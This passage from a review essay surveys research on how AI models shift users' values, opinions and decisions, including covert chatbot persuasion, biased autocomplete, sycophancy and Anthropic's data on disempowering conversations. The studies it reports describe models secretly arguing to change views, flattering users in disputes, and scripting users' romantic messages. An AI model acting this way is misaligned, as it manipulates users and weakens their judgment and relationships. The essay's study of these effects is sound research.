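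Talking to ChatGPT raised scores by 0.43 compared with reading the fixed text. The table shows how much each group's score changed since the first round. These changes are approximate because they are based on rounded figures from Rahman and colleagues. The differences from the control group also adjust for the order of the dilemmas and portraits.

| Group | Change after the AI round | Difference from control | Change one task later |
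|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.55 | +0.43 (d = 0.51) | +0.32 |
| Claude | +0.52 | +0.38 (d = 0.46) | +0.32 |
| Gemini | +0.45 | +0.31 (d = 0.37) | +0.18 |
| Fixed text (control) | +0.11 | | +0.21 |

Most of the shift came from an increase in self-enhancement. Participants' relative score for concern for others fell, but their actual ratings of the portraits expressing that concern hardly changed. If Dana responded like the average participant, she would value achievement more after the chat without caring noticeably less about Luis.

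One task later, the differences between the chat groups and the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08. The chat groups had fallen about halfway back toward where they started, and the control group had kept rising until it met them. Working through several dilemmas, or answering similar questions repeatedly, may have moved everyone a little. If so, the comparison with the control group is the better estimate of the chat's effect, which was no longer detectable by then. The margin of error was about a quarter of a point either way, so part of the effect could have remained.

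The cause of the shift is unclear. The chat took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra thinking may have mattered more than what the assistant wrote. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on the priorities of the Western, educated populations whose values they tend to express. But all three dilemmas came from people torn between their own wishes and someone else's, and a chat with a sensible stranger might also have drawn attention to those wishes. The experiment had no group that talked to a human, so it can't show which explanation is right.

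The participants were also advising strangers. Dana has lived with her priorities for years, and Luis is there to remind her of some of them, so a ten-minute conversation might move her less. But she would probably talk for longer, reveal more and return the next evening. We also don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice, because the researchers did not score which option people recommended. People's advice did share more words and ideas with their own chat than with another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

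People's ratings of the assistant did not predict how much their values moved. Dana would therefore learn little about an assistant's influence on her from her impression that it was fair or that she had kept her distance from it.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People often come to believe what they have just written, so a writing tool that favours one side could change its user's opinions as well as the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They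 were also more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. This time the assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions, which finish a sentence as the user types. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and people's views changed even when they did not accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

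The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither made the shift smaller. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because both methods can protect people against misinformation. One possible reason for the difference is that a misinformation warning gives people a claim to doubt, whereas a biased suggestion may be true and still replace the point the writer would otherwise have made.

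*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how that might happen. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and elaborated on the ones it suggested. If Dana starts a message to Luis with "I want to take this job because", and the assistant offers "it is a great opportunity for growth", she may spend the next minute deciding whether that is right, when she might otherwise have remembered that she wants the job because she is bored.

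These experiments show what a biased assistant can do, but not how biased ordinary assistants are about careers or relationships. Participants also answered the surveys right after writing, so they may have wanted to sound consistent with what they had just argued, and their opinions could have drifted back within days. Still, Rahman and colleagues note in their review of this work that interactive suggestions moved people more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. In their own experiment, people who chatted also moved further than people who read.

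### Trying to change someone's mind

Other researchers gave the assistant an explicit aim. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to move their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

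Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had defended was 7.5 before the chat, 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had also received arguments for strictness, the average rating of the acts those arguments addressed rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the neutral condition stayed at about 5.4. The abstract says the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ reliably from those right after the chat.

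The comparison has a weakness similar to the one Chen and Risen identified in the choice experiments. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway because they are partly due to chance. Ratings of the neutral scenarios started near the middle on average, so they would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out this explanation. A more convincing test would compare persuasive and neutral chats about acts that people had first rated equally harshly.

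The chats also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the manager for his wrongdoing. People who really thought better of him might be expected to want a lighter punishment, so this gives some reason to doubt that the chats changed their moral values.

#### Eight weeks or one conversation

A much larger experiment compared hidden influence over a long period with a single open attempt to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After participants had used the ordinary chatbot for four weeks, some were randomly assigned to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version raised the subject only when a conversation offered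 a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument changed the result by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

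This is partly because the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

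The rarity of covert argument only partly explains its small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people who actually received it by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for the argument heard it more often, but they moved no further.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.06 among those whose chats had offered one in the last seven days. This is consistent with the influence fading, but the comparison is only suggestive because people's choice of topics determined whether they were included.

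A smaller test within the same project is more relevant to Dana. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some people, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably but did not disclose this. It gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

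The eight-week result is therefore more reassuring about elections than about personal decisions. Few people raise basic income with a chatbot, and a chatbot that keeps bringing it up seems odd. Participants rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Dana, however, brings up the job herself and wants to discuss it at length, so an assistant that leaned one way would have a chance to influence her in every reply. But she knows and cares far more about her career than most people do about basic income, which should make her harder to persuade.

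### Taking the user's side

An assistant can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

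The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title covers two of them, with 1,604 people.) In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

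Suppose Dana went to the interview without telling Luis, and they quarrelled when he found out. An assistant that endorses her decision might write that she had every right to explore her options. In the third experiment, people who got this kind of answer rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who got a disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were two to three times as large for some of the imagined disputes, perhaps because people have less at stake in a quarrel they only read about.

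The experiments do not show how much of the difference came from flattery. Neither assistant was neutral, so the disapproving one may have made people more apologetic while the agreeable one left them as they were. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. That is a reasonable justification, but it also suggests that an assistant may not be able to stay out of a quarrel by declining to take sides.

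The agreeable assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be how it affected people's intentions, much as an assistant can affect a choice by leaving options off a list. Dana could care about Luis as much as before and still see no reason to apologise, because nothing in the chat had made her think about how he found out.

People rated the agreeable assistant's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,000 people who spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an assistant. They considered assistants that shared their opinion more competent, trustworthy and persuasive. Both results add to the concern about training assistants on user approval.

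In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed that the reply came from another person rated it more highly than people who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups about equally. Like the failed warnings in the autocomplete experiments, this suggests that scepticism about AI does not by itself protect people from its influence.

### Following personal advice

The studies described so far measured ratings and intentions. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, researchers also asked participants what they did afterwards. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

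Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, presumably about things like which trail to hike. The 16-point gap is a better guide to what was special about personal advice than the 75.6% figure people tend to quote, but even the gap is hard to interpret because the two groups received different amounts of advice about different things.

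More than 60% of people acted on advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. People who discussed careers followed advice less often (65%) than people who discussed health (73%). Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Following advice does not show that a preference changed. Someone whom GPT-4o told to update her CV may have been meaning to do it for months, yet she would still count as having followed the advice. The trial relied on people's own reports and did not ask what they would have done without the advice.

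The conversations about problems lowered well-being for a short time, but two to three weeks later, people who had them did not differ in well-being from people who had chatted about hobbies. A brief dip is unsurprising after 20 minutes spent discussing a failing relationship, so it need not be a bad sign. The lack of a later benefit is more disappointing, but well-being is an imprecise measure of whether advice suited someone, because a person who is right to start looking for another job may still be miserable for a month.

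One experiment also suggests that people can admire AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI advisers also gave more facts and stated their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. The advice could still have influenced individuals, because increases in some people's donations could have offset decreases in others'.

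The quality of an AI's reasons also affects whether people take its advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. So people examine advice to some extent, which protects them from a bad argument for moving to another city, though probably less from a good argument that leaves something out.

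### Wanting to come back

Regular conversations with an AI may matter more than a single one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, so they could increase or decrease this behaviour by degrees. Some people discussed personal and emotional topics, and others British policy.

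At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness about saying goodbye.

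The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the assistant's warmth did. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Relationship-seeking versions of the assistant raised reliance by about 3 points out of 100, and personal topics raised it by about 9. The gap between personal and political topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a chat about pensions policy offers less advice to act on. But the widening suggests that someone who starts taking personal questions to even a fairly cold assistant may come to do so more often.

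Four weeks of conversations with the AI had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health. If they had helped, a growing wish to talk to the AI would resemble a growing wish to see a good friend. Frankfurt would ask whether people endorse this wish, and the ratings give some reason to doubt that they do, because people wanted more conversations while enjoying them less. But nobody asked them directly, and a person can sensibly endorse a habit that no longer excites her.

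### Changed preferences and passing emphasis

The table compares the main results, though their units differ too much for a strict ranking. A dash marks results measured only right after the conversation or writing task.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Exposure | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people reason, without recommending | Up to 10 minutes | 0.37 to 0.51 SD towards personal values | No clear difference one task later |
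| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested biased wording | One writing task | About 0.5 points out of 5 | – |
| Teng and colleagues | Secretly argued about morality | Brief chats | 0.5 to 1.3 points out of 9 | Similar after two weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Favoured one side on a set topic | One task | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Slipped in arguments | Eight weeks | 0.03 SD | – |
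| Velez and colleagues, open | Argued openly | One conversation | 0.36 SD | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, own disputes | Endorsed or disapproved | Eight rounds | 1 point out of 7 | – |

Whether an assistant is meant to persuade does not predict the size of these effects well. Rahman and colleagues' assistants had no side to argue for, yet they moved people about as much, in standard deviations, as the chatbot that openly argued about basic income. This does not mean neutral assistants are as persuasive as partisan ones, since it is probably easier to change how strongly someone feels about achievement for a few minutes than to reverse their view of a policy.

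The length of exposure matters less than how much of the conversation is about the subject. Eight weeks of occasional remarks had less effect than one conversation devoted to the question. Kirk and colleagues' trial is the exception, because participants' attachment to the AI grew over the weeks. But in that trial, the relationship with the AI was, in a sense, the subject of every session.

A shift should at least outlast the conversation to count as a changed preference. By that standard, the value-priorities experiment shows only a temporary change in emphasis. The social media test shows a real but small change of opinion, and Teng and colleagues may have found another if drift towards the middle does not explain their result. Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing a new want, which was for the AI itself. The autocomplete and sycophancy experiments took their measurements too soon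 to show whether the shifts lasted. The advice trial shows that people acted on the advice, but not that they wanted anything different.

Shifts in values sometimes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, which still had detectable effects four weeks later. The effect in their own experiment may have faded sooner because participants spent just ten minutes on a stranger's problem. A person who discusses her own career with an AI every night for a month might keep more of the shift, but no experiment has tested this.

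How long a change lasts is also a separate matter from whether the person should object to it. The open conversation about basic income had one of the larger effects, but people could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, and it may have given them good reasons they had never heard. They would have little reason to object under Christman's test, which is whether a person would resist the process if she paid attention to it. The covert version had almost no effect but fails the test much more clearly. The thinking partner is harder to judge, because nobody had hidden an aim from its users. If Dana reread such a chat and saw that most of it was about her career, she might resent the imbalance or decide that she had needed to talk about her career.

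## What records of real use and users' own reports show

Chat records and users' own accounts show how often people choose to ask assistants about their lives, and whether they want help thinking something through or just an answer. In experiments, people use an assistant because researchers ask them to.

### How often people ask what to do

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, the largest category of use is "asking", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as seeking information or clarification. The other categories are "doing" (requesting an output) and "expressing" (sharing views and feelings without wanting anything back). If Dana wanted to know what teachers earn or whether she should become one, either question would count as asking, so the category is too broad to show how often people seek help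 choosing their goals.

Narrower categories account for much smaller shares of use. Practical guidance makes up 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide, according to OpenAI figures in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), but that includes tutoring and how-to advice. Relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of conversations in OpenAI's 2025 figures, which *How2Everything* (2026) reproduces, though that category might not include a question about a job offer.

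Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to counting conversations like Dana's. The researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and looked for people asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Filtering for unique users left 639,000 conversations, of which about 38,000, or 6%, were requests of this kind. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Career guidance made up about 1.5% of the filtered conversations.

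Even if only a small share of conversations are requests for guidance, a large share of people can make them. Suppose each conversation has a 6% chance of being such a request. After 20 conversations, a person would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of having made at least one. The true figure is lower, because some people ask often and others never do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. These participants were frequent users, though, and 43% used chatbots several times a day.

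*Brainrot* (2026) cites a widely repeated claim from a 2025 review, which ranked organising one's life and finding purpose second and third among all uses of generative AI. The review relied mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, and people are probably more likely to post about finding their purpose than about routine tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

Use seems to deepen with time. Six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan were about neither work nor coursework, and that this share was rising. Self-reflection stood out as a topic in Brazil.

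Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the assistants. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by MIT Media Lab, says of such reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Anyone can examine public collections of chats, but these differ from ordinary use. In the Australian part of WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, practical guidance made up 14.7% of conversations, about half of OpenAI's global figure.

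### Rating the risk in a conversation

Sharma and colleagues went beyond counting topics. In their 1.5 million Claude conversations, from 12 to 19 December 2025, they rated three kinds of disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion potential** is the risk that a conversation leads the user to false beliefs. If Dana says Luis is secretly relieved that she might leave, and the assistant agrees, she may believe something untrue about him.
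- **Value judgment distortion potential** arises when the user hands over moral judgments or her understanding of what matters. Dana might ask whether wanting to move makes her selfish and accept the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential** arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. Dana might have the assistant write the message that tells Luis she is going.

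Each risk has four levels, which the table describes in shortened form.

| Risk | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Assistant is accurate and corrects mistakes | Lets a small error pass | Supports a doubtful belief | Confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment | Helps the user clarify her own values | User sometimes asks its opinion on values | User regularly asks it what is right or wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgment |
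| Action | Helps clarify goals while the user stays in charge | User seeks direction on minor decisions | User hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions across her life |

For value judgments and actions, the rating depends mainly on how much the user hands over to the AI, and good advice does not lower it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whose control over prescriptions creates a potential for disempowerment even if he treats his patients well. The scale also has no positive ratings, so the study can count possible cases of displacement but not cases of clarification. A conversation that helped Dana discover she wanted to teach would be rated "none", the same as one that converted a recipe to metric units.

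To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those irrelevant to disempowerment, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model rating of "mild" counts as agreement with a human rating of "moderate". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with at least one moderate or severe rating. The researchers say the results are too imprecise for definitive estimates.

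### How common the risks were

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor estimate of the risk to someone like Dana.

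Users usually asked for these judgments, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do", and rarely disputed the answers. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave after hearing only the user's side. False beliefs usually grew more elaborate as a conversation went on. When users handed over judgments or actions, they more often did so at a steady level, returning for a decision on each new problem.

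When users handed over actions to Claude, they most often asked it for a full script. Some asked for romantic messages through 50 to more than 100 exchanges in a single conversation. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, told them how many hours to wait before replying, and estimated their chances. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. Claude chose the aim of each message as well as its wording.

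The researchers then looked for signs that the risk had become real, and found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their values in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. In the second group, people who had sent a message that Claude wrote or coached said they regretted it instantly or that it felt "like playing someone else's game". Many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel, so some people may have regretted the result more than not using their own words.

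Sharma and colleagues found no user in their main sample who had made a value judgment that was not her own, though their separate collection of rated conversations did contain some. Their method could hardly have found many, because it relies on the user recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. If an assistant persuades Dana that Luis is holding her back, she will probably thank it rather than report a problem. The method is therefore least able to detect the harm that is central to the displacement hypothesis.

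Risk was also higher in conversations where users treated the assistant as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the most dependent users included people who asked "should I shower or eat first". But the same model rated both these features and the risks from the same text, so a plea such as "tell me what to do" could count towards dependence, authority and action distortion at once. This would produce some of the correlation automatically.

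### Approval in the moment

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three risks. Approval was also above average when users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. The lower approval makes sense because the researchers identified those cases partly by the user's regret.

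The ratings are consistent with the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred the assistant that took their side. But few people rate their chats, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated theirs if the assistant had asked them what they thought.

These ratings matter more if they shape later assistants. Developers often train an assistant using a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited the assistant to take over, for instance by asking what to do, and kept the 360 that most reliably led to disempowering replies. For each, they collected 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger subsets. If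 the model rewarded taking over, the share of disempowering replies among those picked should have risen as the subsets grew.

The share barely changed in either direction. Users seemed to prefer such replies, but this preference model neither favored them nor selected against them, even though suitable alternatives were often available. The result is mildly reassuring about one company's training, but it is not evidence about companies that train more directly on user ratings.

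In the same collection of rated conversations, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though the overall rate stayed below 10%. Users discussed risky topics more often, but the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took months, and a change in the model should have had its effect at once. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would make every other kind of conversation a larger share of rated conversations.

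In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, a Claude model judged that Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People also pushed back more often when discussing relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. Suppose Claude questions whether Dana has thought about Luis's job, then agrees with her after she objects. She may think her reasons changed its answer when her persistence was enough.

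### What one conversation leaves out

A transcript doesn't show how much Dana thought about the offer before she started typing. She may have considered it for three weeks and want a last opinion, or she may have heard about it ten minutes ago. The same question would get the same rating in both cases, although asking it could displace much more of her thinking in the second. The transcript also doesn't show what she did afterward, unless she comes back and says so.

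A transcript also may not show who else a user consulted. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, and others had probably consulted someone without saying so. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Some users told Claude that they could not reach or afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice.

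Sharma and colleagues could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. If one person asked a minor question every night for a year, they would see hundreds of mild cases that seemed to come from different people. Researchers need each person's history to study how a habit grows.

### Asking for a verdict

Some of the researchers who ran the sycophancy experiments have collected such histories. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people treat an assistant as an oracle, defined as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. The researchers sorted requests by task and by whether the user wanted a judgment or material to form her own. The table applies their categories to Dana.

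| Task | Oracle request | Other request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | **Interpreter:** "Is Luis angry with me?" | **Contextualizer:** "What might his silence mean?" |
| Judging what is right | **Evaluator:** "Am I selfish to want this?" | **Deliberator:** "How might other people see it?" |
| Choosing an action | **Decision-maker:** "Which job should I take?" | **Strategist:** "What are my options?" |
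| Expressing oneself | **Ghost-writer:** "Write to Luis for me." | **Editor:** "Make my message shorter." |

A ghost-writer drafts, a decision-maker decides, and a strategist mostly suggests. The typology has no separate category for questioning because it classifies what the user requests, not how the assistant replies.

The researchers first applied it to about 60,000 WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, and to 8,500 prompts that 1,058 people wrote for ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection. An AI model assigned the categories. It agreed with each of two human experts on a little under three-quarters of a test sample, about as consistently as the experts agreed with each other. It classed 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts as subjective personal questions.

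When people wanted to choose an action, about 45% of their requests asked for a decision and the rest asked for options or approaches. When they wanted to understand or judge something, more than 90% of requests asked for a verdict. The second figure probably exaggerates how much people defer, because someone could ask a friend "Is Luis angry with me?" without feeling bound by the answer. The researchers also excluded messages in which people only describe their situation or feelings, since these contain no explicit request. The comparison therefore leaves out messages from people who use a chat as a diary and may be thinking for themselves.

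In ThoughtTrace, people aged 34 and under made oracle requests more often than older people, and men made them more often than women. The age difference remained after the researchers accounted for sex, education, topic and frequency of AI use. We can't tell from this difference whether today's young adults will keep the habit, or whether people of any age ask for more verdicts when they face first jobs and new relationships.

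### Four years of the same people's chats

For the longer histories, 52 Americans uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude records to a tool that classified them. They had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. All 52 already used an assistant regularly for personal matters, so the results describe committed users.

Within each person's record, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, if half of Dana's personal questions were oracle requests this year, about 58% would be next year and 66% the year after. Requests to interpret a situation grew fastest and requests for decisions also grew, while requests for options declined. The comparison is within individuals, so the rise cannot be due to newcomers with different habits.

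The trend is less dramatic by other measures. The number of oracle requests more than doubled each year, but so did the total number of messages. Their share of all messages stayed about level, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. WildChat showed no overall rise either, although requests for interpretation increased there too. Assistants also improved greatly over these four years. Asking ChatGPT which job to take would have been unwise in 2022, so people may have become more direct because the answers became more useful.

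Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who find an assistant reliable on facts come to expect the same certainty from it about personal matters. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users who treat ChatGPT as an adviser consult it on health and finance as well as history and technical problems.

To test whether people expect something different from an AI than from a person, the researchers had 520 Americans discuss a real decision of their own with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages from people who knew and 11% from those who believed they were talking to a person. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. The AI also wrote differently when posing as a person, which could explain some of the gap.

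In a separate three-week trial with 1,015 people, oracle requests made up about 5.5% of messages from people who had a flattering or a challenging assistant, compared with about 4.4% from those who had a balanced one. An assistant's manner may therefore affect how much people delegate to it, even if it does not flatter them. There was no sign that the gap grew over the three weeks.

### Seeing one's own record

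The 52 participants ranked the ways they used AI before uploading their histories, and only 12 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, but it was the most common use in the records. They ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it came second to last in the records. When an oracle role was among a participant's three most common uses, the participant had ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles.

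Some of this discrepancy may have arisen because the participants and the classifier interpreted the categories differently. But random confusion would not make people consistently overestimate how much of their use was more independent. They seem to have remembered doing more of the thinking than they did.

The participants then saw a report with charts of their records. They rated it as accurate (5.9 out of 7) and somewhat surprising (5.3), and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise in their own words. One "felt a little gross". Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" A third said stress and big decisions led them to let AI decide, but they preferred to work things out themselves once life was back to normal. If that pattern is common, people are most likely to let AI decide when the decision is important.

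Of the 52 committed users, 25 thought they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 thought they used it too much and four too little, so just over half did not fully endorse how much they used it. When asked what they would change, 19 planned to make fewer oracle requests, while seven wanted to use AI more. These answers address Frankfurt's question of whether a person stands behind her own desire more directly than a thumbs up does.

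The wording of the charts may have contributed to their discomfort. The researchers avoided mentioning harms, but they labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few adults would like to see most of their questions under the first label. The same records might have caused less regret if the labels had been "Give me a clear opinion" and "List some possibilities". The researchers did not follow up to see whether people changed anything.

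### Who sets the direction

Other records give a more favourable picture of how people work with AI. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers design their own studies of its usage data, but showed them only aggregated results. A Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated something that affected others or was hard to undo. However, the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote.

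The Stanford group also found that friction was common and often useful. When Claude misunderstood a request, people had to work out what was unclear and say it better. A goal might become clearer in the same way. If Dana asks for a plan for next year and gets one about promotion, she might realize from her annoyance that she no longer cares about promotion. But this depends on the draft being wrong in a way obvious enough for her to notice. Much of the evidence also concerns professional work, where people often know what a good result looks like before they begin.

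### What heavy users say they get from it

Interviews can reveal users' purposes that are missing from transcripts. In *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) screened 78 people in South Korea and interviewed the seven who used AI for the widest range of tasks, such as choosing clothes, handling conflicts and picking courses.

Several students went to ChatGPT for support rather than a decision. Two described presenting a choice they already leaned towards, such as where to live, because they wanted the confidence to go ahead. One of these two also used ChatGPT to talk herself out of impulse purchases she knew were irrational. Another student used it to justify his impulse purchases, and chose it over his friends because he expected it to say what he wanted to hear.

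Others reported learning something about themselves. A doctoral student who considered himself socially unaware described a past conflict with his advisor to ChatGPT. It supported some of his complaints but pointed out that his confrontational reply went against Korean academic conventions, which he had not expected. When he was choosing a present, he also valued its questions, such as whether the person usually wore gold or silver. Participants liked being able to raise personal matters without fear of judgment.

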